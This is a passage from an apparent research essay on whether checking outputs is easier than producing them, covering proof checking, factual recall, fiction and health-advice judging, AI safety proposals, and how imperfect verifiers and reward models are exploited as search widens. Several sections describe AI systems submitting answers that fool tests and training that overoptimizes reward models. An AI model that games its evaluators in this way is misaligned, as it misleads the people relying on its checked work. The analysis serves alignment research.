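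After the two talked, Turner decided that much of the disagreement came from his own unclear writing. He added a note that he meant agents for which the grader's output is the main or only thing they optimize. Byrnes later made a similar distinction between a person who does what feels like a good idea, as everybody does, and a hedonist who looks for whatever will produce that feeling. Turner found nothing in this to disagree with. But this narrows his argument, since most systems that search with an evaluator's help are not hedonists in this sense.

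### Motives and products

Turner's argument about motives holds up well. An agent that wants only a high grade has a reason to look for the evaluator's errors, and it will get better at finding them as it becomes more intelligent. But a product can search against an evaluator even if no part of it wants a high grade. One example is the system that writes 50 repairs for a faulty program and submits the one that passes the most tests. Even if the model has no interest in the tests, the system may submit a repair that passes because of a gap in them. A model that did want to pass would write more such repairs.

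The distinction is even less clear during training. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers "helper" models, such as those that supply a training signal for a main system or inspect it for hidden goals. A helper is more likely to be exploited if the main system trains on its output or understands its own situation, and less likely if the main system pursues a goal that has little to do with that output. Turner's definition covers only the finished agent's goals, not the pressure on an evaluator during training. He proposes creating a diamond-seeking AI by rewarding a pretrained model for collecting diamonds, which requires someone or something to recognize diamonds. If a developer has an evaluator that can do this, a rival can have one too, and can also use it to choose among the finished agent's plans.

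Would the waste make such a rival lose? Take the company from the cost example, whose search with a one-cent test gave it a correct answer for $5.50, while an expert charged $400. Suppose now that the search still produces an accepted answer for every $5.50 it spends, but that a share f of the accepted answers only fool the test. If customers notice these at once and ask for replacements, then

cost per good answer = $5.50 / (1 − f)

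The company's cost per good answer is $7.86 if 30% of the accepted answers are bad and $55 if 90% are. The company stays cheaper than the expert until nearly 99% are bad. For Turner's argument to hold, the alternative would have to be much cheaper than this expert, such as an agent that cares about the task and finds good answers with far less search. Turner offered no measurements to show that such an agent would be cheaper, and Dai offered none to show that it would be more expensive.

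Bad answers can also do damage before anyone notices them. If each bad answer costs the company $1,000 in compensation and 30% of accepted answers are bad, a good answer costs about $436, and the expert is the better choice. If the damage falls on somebody else, or is discovered only years later, the company's cost per sale remains $5.50. The company has no financial reason to harden the test or build a different kind of agent, even if both would be cheaper for society.

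## Where checking has been measured to be easier, and where not

Leike and Wentworth argued mostly from examples they had picked, but several research groups have compared checking with producing on mathematical proofs, facts, fiction, health advice and research proposals. Most measured accuracy. Few reported the resources a check takes, though some gave enough detail to work them out. For short fiction, checking was more accurate than writing but took more resources.

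### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A human or AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program confirms that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or an earlier step. It can often check in minutes a proof that took people years to find, which is about as large as the gap between generation and verification gets. It almost never accepts an invalid proof, because every proof has to pass a small, heavily tested piece of code.

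The program can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0. Someone who writes "for all natural numbers" and forgets to exclude 0 has written a false statement, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI system asked to prove or disprove it could return a valid one-line disproof.

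Anyone would notice that mistake, because the theorem is famous. It is harder to notice a statement that is too easy to prove. A theorem about "every even prime greater than 2" is true whatever its conclusion, since there are no such primes. Lean also defines a number divided by zero as zero, so a formula containing a fraction may mean something unintended when the denominator is zero.

Somebody therefore has to read the statement and all the definitions it depends on. For a theorem about whole numbers, these may take only a line or two, but in a newer area of mathematics the definitions can run to many pages, and perhaps only a specialist would notice a missing condition. Reading them is still usually much less work than reading the proof, and one careful reading is enough for any number of candidate proofs. But a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true, or to use the idea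 elsewhere, still has to study the proof.

### Proofs in ordinary prose

People write most proofs in ordinary prose, which no proof assistant can check directly. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, measured how well AI models check such proofs. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from ten mathematical olympiads, and kept 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps. Mathematical experts marked each step right or wrong, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. They marked 58% of the steps right. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

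The marking took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. That includes three rounds of review, so a single reading took less. Gemini took at most 15 minutes to write a solution. Even with official solutions to compare against, as the experts had here, people can easily take longer to check a model's mathematics than the model took to produce it.

Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 models to mark the same steps. They reported two averages for each model. If a is the share of correct steps that a model accepts and b is the share of wrong steps that it rejects, these are

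m = (a + b) / 2 and h = 2ab / (a + b)

The second average, h, is low whenever either share is low. Together, m and h determine both shares, which are m + √(m(m − h)) and m − √(m(m − h)). For Llama-3.3-70B, m was 54.3% and h was 18.4%, so the shares are about 98% and 10%. Since the weaker models erred by accepting nearly every step, the 10% must be the share of wrong steps that Llama caught. For GPT-5, the best of the 29 models, the shares are 94% and 79%. If it was also more likely to accept a wrong step than to reject a correct one, it accepted about one wrong step in five.

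The models that graded generously missed gaps that a careful reader would catch. In one solution, Gemini proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The human markers objected, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without comment.

An evaluator's performance on easier problems poorly predicted its performance on harder ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained specifically to score steps of mathematical reasoning, scored 78 on an older test of finding the first mistake in a solution. It scored 37 on the new problems, where random guessing would score 50.

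Pandit and colleagues had each of the three models that wrote the solutions mark its own work. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that verifiers may not need to be as strong as the models they check.

The comparison is partly misleading. A checker that accepts every step marks exactly as many steps correctly as the author wrote correctly, so a checker that beats that number is doing better than accepting everything. But on a problem where only 30% of the steps are right, a checker that tosses a coin gets 50%, so it also seems to find checking easier than solving. The average m is a fairer measure because a coin toss always scores 50% on it. Over all the solutions, GPT-5 scored 87%, Gemini 83% and Claude Sonnet 4 71%, so all three were telling good steps from bad ones. The study doesn't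 show how much they would gain by selecting among their own solutions, because each model wrote only one solution per problem.

How well a model checks a solution also depends on which model wrote it. Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's. Gemini and GPT-5 were worst at catching mistakes in Gemini's solutions, while Claude's mistakes were the easiest for all three models to catch. The stronger models' mistakes were harder to catch, so an evaluator that works well on today's generator may do worse on a better one.

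The checkers did better when they reasoned for longer. The open model gpt-oss-120B had an h of 61% with brief reasoning and 75% with long reasoning. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick checks by its smaller relative, gpt-oss-20B, hardly helped. Voting helps when mistakes vary from one check to the next, but repeated quick checks of a proof probably miss the same things. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker has to follow a proof step by step, so one long check is more useful than several quick ones.

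All of these models are more than a year old. The 2026 models are much better at mathematics, and they probably check proofs better too, since the better solvers in this study were generally also the better checkers. But they also write proofs that are harder to check.

### Facts

For facts, Davidson and colleagues found that the gap depends on how often the fact appeared in training. To control that frequency, they invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote each fact in ten ways and trained eight open models, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, on the sentences. After each pass through the data, they asked each model to supply the answer, to confirm the right answer, and to reject a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in the training data.

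Every model learned to recognize the right answer before it could produce it. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the difference between recognizing a name on a list and remembering it. With little exposure, a model could neither check the answer nor produce it, and with more it could only check. With enough exposure, most models could do both, but one small model, Phi-4 Mini, still had a gap when training ended.

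The gap can reopen. After further training on unrelated facts, the models soon could no longer supply the invented answers, but they still recognized many of them.

The training data of commercial models isn't public, so Davidson and colleagues tested these models on subjects that people write about to different degrees. They asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models for stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could often supply and check recent prices, could check many older basketball scores that they couldn't supply, and never became reliable on lottery numbers. The order is the same as in the experiment, although recent and old events may differ in more than how much people write about them.

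For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When checking a proposed score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, an average of 84%. Random guessing would get half of these checks right but is unlikely to produce a correct score. On a scale where guessing counts as 0% and perfect accuracy as 100%, checking therefore falls to 68% while giving the score stays at about 50%. This reduces the gap from 34 points to about 18.

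The model is useful for choosing between two candidate scores. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about one of these games and Alice is right. If the model checks each score separately and its two verdicts are independent, it accepts only Alice's with probability 0.80 × 0.88, or 70%, and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

The model's checking would be nearly useless for finding the final score by search. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible scores and the model accepts 12% of the wrong ones. Generate-and-test would then return about 120 wrong scores, along with the right one 80% of the time.

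These results may explain why Song and colleagues earlier found no gap on one factual benchmark when they measured how much models gain by reweighting their own answers. A model would show little or no gap if it had barely encountered most of the benchmark's facts, or had encountered them so often that it could already supply them. Self-checking is also harder than settling Alice and Bob's dispute, because the wrong answers come from the model itself and are therefore the ones it finds most plausible.

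Checking fails when a fact has changed. When Davidson and colleagues trained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted both answers as correct. Nothing in the training sentences indicated that the old answer had become wrong, and real news often omits this too. Commercial models showed a milder form of the problem with the weekly Billboard music chart. They were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than a song that had held the given position a week earlier or later.

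Longer reasoning improved checking for proofs but not for facts. On facts, it left the commercial models' overall accuracy at checking about the same and made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. A proof contains the material needed to judge it, whereas a model that never learned a basketball score can't work it out by reasoning. A second model's errors aren't fully independent of the first's. On stock prices, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as they would have by chance.

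### Fiction and health advice

Fiction fails the first of Wei's five conditions, since people don't agree on what a good story is. It was also among the outputs that led some researchers to doubt that models could judge their own work. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models may not understand what they can create. If a model can write a good story but can't tell that it is good, having it choose among its own drafts won't help.

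In the best-of-N experiment by Motwani and colleagues, though, selection did help with short fiction. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model on such choices. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model judged them in pairs. Stories that won more comparisons received a higher reward. The judge used one criterion at first, such as whether the plot is clear, and Motwani and colleagues added another every 100 training steps.

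Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories, one by the trained model and one by the original, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. The training used no human judgments of stories and no stronger model, so the improvement came from the model's own ability to tell its better stories from its worse ones and from a list of criteria that people had written.

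All three annotators chose the same story in 70.8% of the comparisons, so two of them picked at random agreed about 81% of the time, compared with 58% by chance. They therefore disagreed 53% less often than chance would predict, while the figure for NeurIPS committees deciding whether to accept a paper was 31–35%. Judging a story is supposed to be more subjective than judging a paper, but these annotators had an easier comparison, between a model and an improved version of it.

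AI judges agreed less on how much better the trained model was. On one writing benchmark, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model to the original in 69% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.5 in 59%. Claude's preference reversed when it instead scored each story against a list of criteria. It gave the trained model a slightly lower average, 40.0 out of 100 against 40.8 for the original.

Checking the eight stories took a lot of work. They make 28 pairs, and judging each pair on 13 criteria takes 364 verdicts. Each verdict is short, but the judge has to read two stories to reach it. Motwani and colleagues note that a tournament would need far fewer comparisons.

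Motwani and colleagues used the same method on HealthBench, a set of conversations in which people ask for health advice. The trained model scored 14.6% higher than the original, while the same model trained with a fixed list of criteria gained 8.3%. Comparing answers in pairs added little here, since scoring each answer separately, while still adding the criteria one at a time, gave a gain of 13.4%. They think this is because criteria for health advice are easier to apply. Whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects is nearly a matter of fact, so the judge can score it without seeing another answer. These scores don't measure whether patients would be healthier, which takes much longer to find out.

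When Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write stories using a single criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell. They chose when to change the criteria based on this result.

### Research proposals

The work that Leike most wants to delegate is the hardest to test, because nobody has an answer key for which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used researchers' preferences instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

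Before discussion, researchers comparing two proposals for the same question agreed on the better one 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise a researcher's agreement with people outside the conversation, which was 49% afterward. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68%, only for judgments that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. These made up less than a fifth of the judgments.

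Baig and colleagues built their test from 92 pairs of proposals that a single researcher had scored at least two points apart, limiting how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal in 77% of these pairs. That figure applies to the minority of cases where an expert saw a clear difference. For ordinary pairs, with about ten minutes spent on each proposal, the study found almost no sign that experts can tell which is better, or at least that they mean the same thing by "better".

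Collecting the labels took four researchers 90 hours, at two and a half hours for every five questions. That is about one hour for each pair in the final test.

The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60% of 92 pairs. Every other model was close enough to 50% that it might have been guessing. The 60% could also be chance. Guessing on 92 pairs typically gives a score about five points above or below 50%, and the best of 19 independent guessers would be expected to get close to 60%.

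Two results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, with a similar rise when it scored one proposal at a time. It was also right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing.

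Baig and colleagues found a likely cause. When two proposals answered the same question, the models favored the one that answered it more directly, although both the models and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed the models' judgments, shifting their stated probabilities by as much as 25 points.

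Readers of the *TASTE* announcement objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not. One of its authors agreed it would be more precise to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers did after a discussion. Another reader thought neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. A careful review might take a day per proposal, and the study doesn't show how much better people or models would do with that much time.

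*TASTE* measures only checking, so it can't show a gap by itself. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well AI agents produce research ideas. It gives them the literature of a field up to the end of 2025, has them write proposals, and compares these with the papers that researchers in the field published in 2026. Over more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, the agents fell well short of the human researchers. They were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into the specific approaches that people went on to use. Proposals score higher when they resemble the published papers, so a brilliant idea that nobody pursued would lower an agent's score.

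By these measures, models are weak at both judging and proposing research. The two scores can't be compared, because one measures agreement on pairs and the other measures resemblance to a field's output, so whether judging research is easier than proposing it remains unmeasured. A more objective standard would help, and citations are the obvious candidate. *TastyBench* found that models were bad at predicting which papers would collect citations fastest, but it also cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

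### Which research is easier to check

How easy research is to check depends largely on its goal. If the goal is to improve a score, such as how often a model gives in to flattery on a fixed set of questions, the evaluator only has to rerun the test. When research tries to explain something, the evaluator has to judge whether the experiment was fair and whether the explanation predicts new results. This takes expertise, but experiments on AI models are fast, and a sceptic can usually repeat one.

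Some alignment research consists of arguments that make no prediction anyone can test yet, such as the argument that a training method will remain safe for systems much more capable than any that exist. People can only think such arguments through and debate them, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Experiments may still help indirectly. Researchers can plant errors in such arguments and measure how many a reviewer finds, although planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

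The proposals in *TASTE* were all for experiments, so they belong to the more checkable part of the field. The researchers still found them hard to judge, probably because they had to predict which experiments would be worth running. After an experiment, there are results to examine, so a developer who can run 100 proposed experiments may only need to be good at judging results. If each experiment takes a month and a large share of the company's computers, the developer has to choose beforehand, and weak judgment of proposals limits progress.

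In the discussion of *TASTE*, one author expected models to improve quickly at choosing research with a clear measure of success, because developers can train on that measure. The author was unsure how much of the improvement would carry over to research without such a measure. This is a serious uncertainty for Leike's plan to start with the measurable parts of alignment research.

The table compares the domains. It omits secure code, where a reviewer must rule out every flaw, because none of these studies tested it.

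| Domain | Evaluator | Cost of a check | Does the gap hold? | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Proof assistant, plus a person who reads the statement | Often minutes of computer time, plus one careful reading | Yes, in cost | A formal statement that doesn't say what its author meant |
| Olympiad proofs in prose | Human experts | About 2.5 hours per solution, with reviews | Not in cost, when a model writes the proof in 15 minutes | Long proofs in which one bad step spoils the rest |
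| Olympiad proofs in prose | AI model | One long stretch of reasoning | Probably, in accuracy, for strong models | Weak checkers that accept nearly everything; subtle errors by strong authors |
| Facts | AI model | One short question | Yes, in accuracy, for facts the model has met sometimes but not often | Facts that have changed; many plausible wrong answers |
| Short fiction | The model that wrote it | 28 comparisons per criterion for eight stories | Yes, in accuracy; not in cost | Long training on a fixed criterion |
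| Health advice | The model that wrote it | The same, or one score per answer and criterion | Probably, in accuracy | Anything the criteria leave out, including patients' actual health |
| AI safety proposals | Researchers | About 10 minutes per proposal, including discussion | Unmeasured; agreement is near chance for most pairs | Differences in opinion about what is worth doing |
| AI safety proposals | AI model | A few thousand words of reasoning at most | Unmeasured; the best model agrees with researchers on 60% of clear cases | Order of presentation; too much weight on answering the question asked |

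## What happens to an imperfect evaluator as search grows

Most evaluators make mistakes. GPT-5, for example, accepted about one wrong step in five when it marked olympiad proofs. A system that generates 100 candidates gives its evaluator 100 chances to make such a mistake, and then submits a candidate that the evaluator approved.

### The ceiling on repeated sampling

Suppose a generator produces a correct candidate with probability p on each try. A verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability t, its true accept rate, and an incorrect one with probability f, its false accept rate. The probability that a try produces a correct candidate and the verifier accepts it is a = tp. The probability that the verifier accepts a candidate, correct or not, is s = a + f(1 − p).

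The system generates N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. The verifier accepts at least one candidate with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and an accepted candidate is right with probability a/s, so

chance of submitting a right answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar (2026) proves this formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, along with a more general one for several generators. Sampling more candidates makes the verifier more likely to accept one, but it doesn't make an accepted candidate more likely to be right. The system's success rate can therefore never exceed a/s.

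On a hard task, the generator might produce a correct answer 1% of the time (p), with a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers (t) and 2% of wrong ones (f). Then 0.9% of all samples are both correct and accepted (a), and 2.88% are accepted in total (s). The ceiling on accuracy is a/s, or about 31%, however many samples the search draws.

| Candidates | No false accepts | f = 0.1% | f = 2% |
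|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 60% | 57% | 30% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 31% |

With ten candidates, the false accepts lower the success rate by less than one percentage point, so a developer who tested only small searches would hardly notice them. With 100 candidates, they halve it. The next 900 candidates add less than two points.

The ceiling falls as tasks get harder. At p = 1%, the odds that a random candidate is right are 1 to 99. Acceptance multiplies the odds by t/f, which is 45 for this verifier, so an accepted candidate has odds of 45 to 99, or about a 31% chance of being right. The same verifier has a ceiling of 98% at p = 50%, 83% at p = 10%, and 4% at p = 0.1%.

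This is a problem for search because large numbers of candidates are most useful on tasks that the generator rarely gets right. For a ceiling of 90%, the verifier can accept at most one in 1,000 wrong candidates when p is 1%, and one in 10,000 when p is 0.1%.

### Why late answers are worse

A company usually has both easy and hard tasks and doesn't know which are which. Suppose the generator's success rate is 50% on half the tasks and 0.1% on the other half, and the company submits the first candidate that the verifier accepts for each task. About 6% of the answers accepted on the first try are wrong. Among the answers first accepted on the tenth try, 87% are wrong, because nearly all the easy tasks already have an accepted answer by then and the remaining tasks are mostly hard.

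Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this effect on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before a verifier accepted one, and had human experts re-mark a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% of solutions to problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two AI judges showed the same trend, but their rejection rates were at most about half the experts'.

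Such mistakes also get into training data. Rao and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer accepted solutions to rejected ones. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 2 to 16 tripled the number of training examples, adding about 11,000, but the model's average score on five mathematics tests fell from 21.7% to 20.7%. The averages varied by only 0.3 to 0.5 points between runs, so the extra examples seem to have made the model slightly worse. The researchers blame solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

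Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in programming. Their verifier was the set of tests that comes with HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks. They used a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. One task asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

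In one study, a system earned one point for a right program, lost points for a wrong one, and got nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

Why would it be best to stop after a few free attempts? If the company knew p for a task, it never would be. With a penalty of c points, the expected score is

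(1 − (1 − s)^N) × (a/s − c(1 − a/s))

The second factor doesn't depend on N, so the company should keep going until the verifier accepts something if the factor is positive, and shouldn't start if it is negative. At a penalty of four, the factor is positive when more than 80% of accepted answers are right. For the verifier with t = 90% and f = 2%, this requires p to be above about 8%.

Stopping partway makes sense only because the company doesn't know p and each rejected attempt is evidence that the task is hard. In the half-easy, half-hard example, the company should stop after three attempts if the penalty is four points, and after six if the penalty is one point.

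Later answers get worse faster for some models than for others. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama models it rose slowly, so the best number of attempts was much larger when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They also traced much of the problem to a subset of tasks with poor tests, so the results may improve with a more thorough test suite.

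### Weak and strong generators

Search is often attractive because it might let a cheap model match an expensive one. Stroebl and colleagues calculated how often each model's programs would be correct if it could keep trying until one passed the original tests. Several weaker models still did worse than GPT-4o did with a single attempt, so no number of attempts would close the gap.

Iyengar's results at first seem to contradict this. On the same tasks, only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, but 31% of GPT-4o's did. A strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, as Pandit and colleagues also found for olympiad proofs.

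Both results can hold because a strong model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose, using invented success rates, that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and that the tests pass every right program. With false accept rates of 1.5% for the weak model's wrong programs and 31% for the strong model's, 88% of the weak model's passing programs are right, compared with 95% of the strong model's. Because the false accept rate depends on the generator as well as the verifier, a developer has to measure it again after upgrading the generator.

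### Picking the highest score

Many evaluators score each candidate, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. How much this helps depends on the kind of errors in the scores.

The mildest case is one in which true quality and score are jointly normal with correlation r. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a short proof of what happens:

1. Measure both quantities in standard deviations from their averages. Then quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise, where the noise has an average of zero and is independent of the score.
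2. The system looks only at the scores, so the noise in the winning candidate still averages zero.
3. The winner's expected quality is therefore r times the expected highest score.

A perfect evaluator has r = 1, so an imperfect one achieves a fraction r of the gain a perfect one would achieve from the same candidates. As long as r is positive, more candidates never make the expected result worse. But adding candidates can be an inefficient substitute for improving the evaluator. With r = 0.5, a system needs nearly 600 candidates to match what a perfect evaluator achieves with ten.

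When a search picks the option with the highest score, that score will usually be too high. Suppose three projects are all worth nothing, and a planner's estimate of each has a normal error with a standard deviation of $1 million. The highest of the three estimates will average $850,000, and with 30 such projects it will average about $2 million. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. The disappointment gets smaller as the true values lie further apart, and this pattern held after they corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007.

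Their remedy is to use Bayesian methods to pull each estimate toward what the planner would have expected before making it. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and the planner had no reason to favor any project, this lowers the high estimates without changing their order. The planner picks the same project and is no longer disappointed. So the optimizer's curse inflates people's expectations without, by itself, leading them to choose badly.

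An evaluator's errors can do more damage when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors are common enough for a search to find. If errors are normally distributed, only about one candidate in 3.5 million has an error more than five standard deviations above average. Suppose instead that an evaluator scores candidates perfectly except for one in 1,000, chosen at random, to which it adds between a hundred and a million points. If the search finds one of these candidates, that candidate wins, and if it finds several, the one with the largest bonus almost always wins. Either way, the winner is on average about as good as a candidate picked at random.

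The expected gain in true quality, in standard deviations, is then:

| Candidates | Perfect evaluator | Normal errors, r = 0.5 | One large error per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

With 100 candidates, the evaluator with rare large errors is much better than the noisy one. Its gain over picking a candidate at random peaks at about 140 candidates and has vanished by 10,000. Quality doesn't fall below the random level because the errors are unrelated to quality. If only gibberish triggered the errors, the system would end up submitting gibberish.

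The noisy evaluator shouldn't be called exploitable, because a wider search still improves the result. The evaluator with rare large errors is exploitable, but only by a search wide enough to find those errors. Similarly, the reliability of the verifier with a 2% false accept rate depends on the generator. It is reliable when the generator is right half the time, but when the generator is right only 1% of the time, most of the answers it approves are wrong.

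A correlation measured on ordinary candidates is a poor guide to which kind of evaluator a developer has. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's tests, with 4,096 candidates, an evaluator with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of what a perfect one did. In another, with 32 candidates, AI judges of computer code achieved 74% despite a correlation of 0.12. Iyengar proves that, as the number of candidates grows, performance depends on the share of right answers among the very highest scores. Choosing answers by a score that combines many evaluators gave right answers to 86–93% of the problems on a mathematics test, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On graduate-level science questions, the same method got about 43% right, less than a single call to one judge.

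### Experiments where more search did harm

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a verifier to predict whether a solution to a grade-school math problem was right, and submitted the solution it scored highest. When the verifier chose among 100 solutions, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered once. Accuracy kept rising up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. The researchers attributed the decline to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", although training had not rewarded the generator for fooling it.

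The verifier had trained on 100 solutions per problem. A type of mistake that appears once in 1,000 solutions would be missing from about 90% of those sets, which may be why a wider search found mistakes that the verifier couldn't detect. Cobbe and colleagues got better results by choosing the most common answer among the highest-scoring solutions. With 3,200 solutions, using about the top 30 worked best, so that one badly misjudged solution couldn't decide the answer.

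A year later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall more systematically. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model play the part of the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used those to select a language model's answers, and checked how highly the large one rated the results. For best-of-N selection, the true score followed

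true score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the system's answers from what the language model would normally write, α is the initial benefit of selection, and β determines how quickly errors reduce that benefit. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

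The true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Since d grows very slowly with N, the decline is gradual. If the peak comes at 100 candidates, the formula predicts that the true score won't return to its starting level until about five million. A company that draws somewhat too many candidates therefore wastes computation but loses little quality.

Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, because each training step builds on the one before. Here true quality followed the curve d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. But reinforcement learning needed a larger d than best-of-N selection, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing the model for moving away from the original, as some of Turner's commenters proposed for planning. In Gao's setup, the penalty had the same effect on true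 quality as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain the fall in true quality, because with such errors it would keep rising with the score. They think the small reward models had learned rules that worked only for ordinary answers. For example, if longer answers are usually better, a reward model may learn to favor length, and selection then favors answers so long that the rule no longer holds. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem. Using a larger language model to write the answers didn't make it noticeably worse, but they tried only two sizes. They also warned that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate an evaluator deliberately.

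Leaving out the reward model and training directly on people's preferences doesn't avoid exploitation, because the preference data is also an imperfect guide and a model can follow it too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits direct training, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

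Whether quality falls or merely stops rising seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves the word "overoptimization" for a fall, but both outcomes matter to a developer who pays for search. Reddy and Karmakar saw both in experiments with small computer programs. Their evaluator used a program's length and the operations it contained to predict, without running it, how many of eight test cases it would pass. In the smaller experiment, programs passed 8% of the test cases without selection. The pass rate peaked at around 512 candidates and fell back to 10% at 2,048, while selecting programs by running them reached 83%. In a larger experiment with about ten billion possible programs, quality levelled off instead of falling.

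Training against an evaluator did much more damage. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a language model against a fixed reward model, the reward kept climbing while the score from running the code fell by 90%.

### Dividing a budget between sampling and checking

Producing a right answer is often easier than identifying it. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems when given 10,000 tries at each, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%. The gap suggests that the developer should put more resources into checking, but that works only if the extra checks provide new information.

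Iyengar compared one call to an AI judge with a majority vote over nine calls, drawn from a pool of eight judges. On one set of mathematics problems, the vote raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio of the two rates, t/f, fell from 1.84 to 1.79, and the system's success rate hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote usually accepted them too.

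On graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes varied more. With nine calls, the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. This raised the system's success rate by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64. Better checking helps more in a wider search because a wider search comes closer to the ceiling.

How strict a verifier should be also depends on the number of candidates, N. When N is small, the chance of success is roughly N × a, so accepting right answers matters most. When N is large, the chance is close to a/s, and rejecting wrong answers matters more. Both effects appear in Iyengar's data on AI agents that repair real software. With one attempt per problem, the agent fixed 32.5% of the problems when the system submitted every repair, but 25.1% when it submitted only those an AI verifier rated at least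 50% likely to be right, because some of the rejected repairs were right and there was no second attempt to replace them. A strict threshold became worthwhile from about four attempts.

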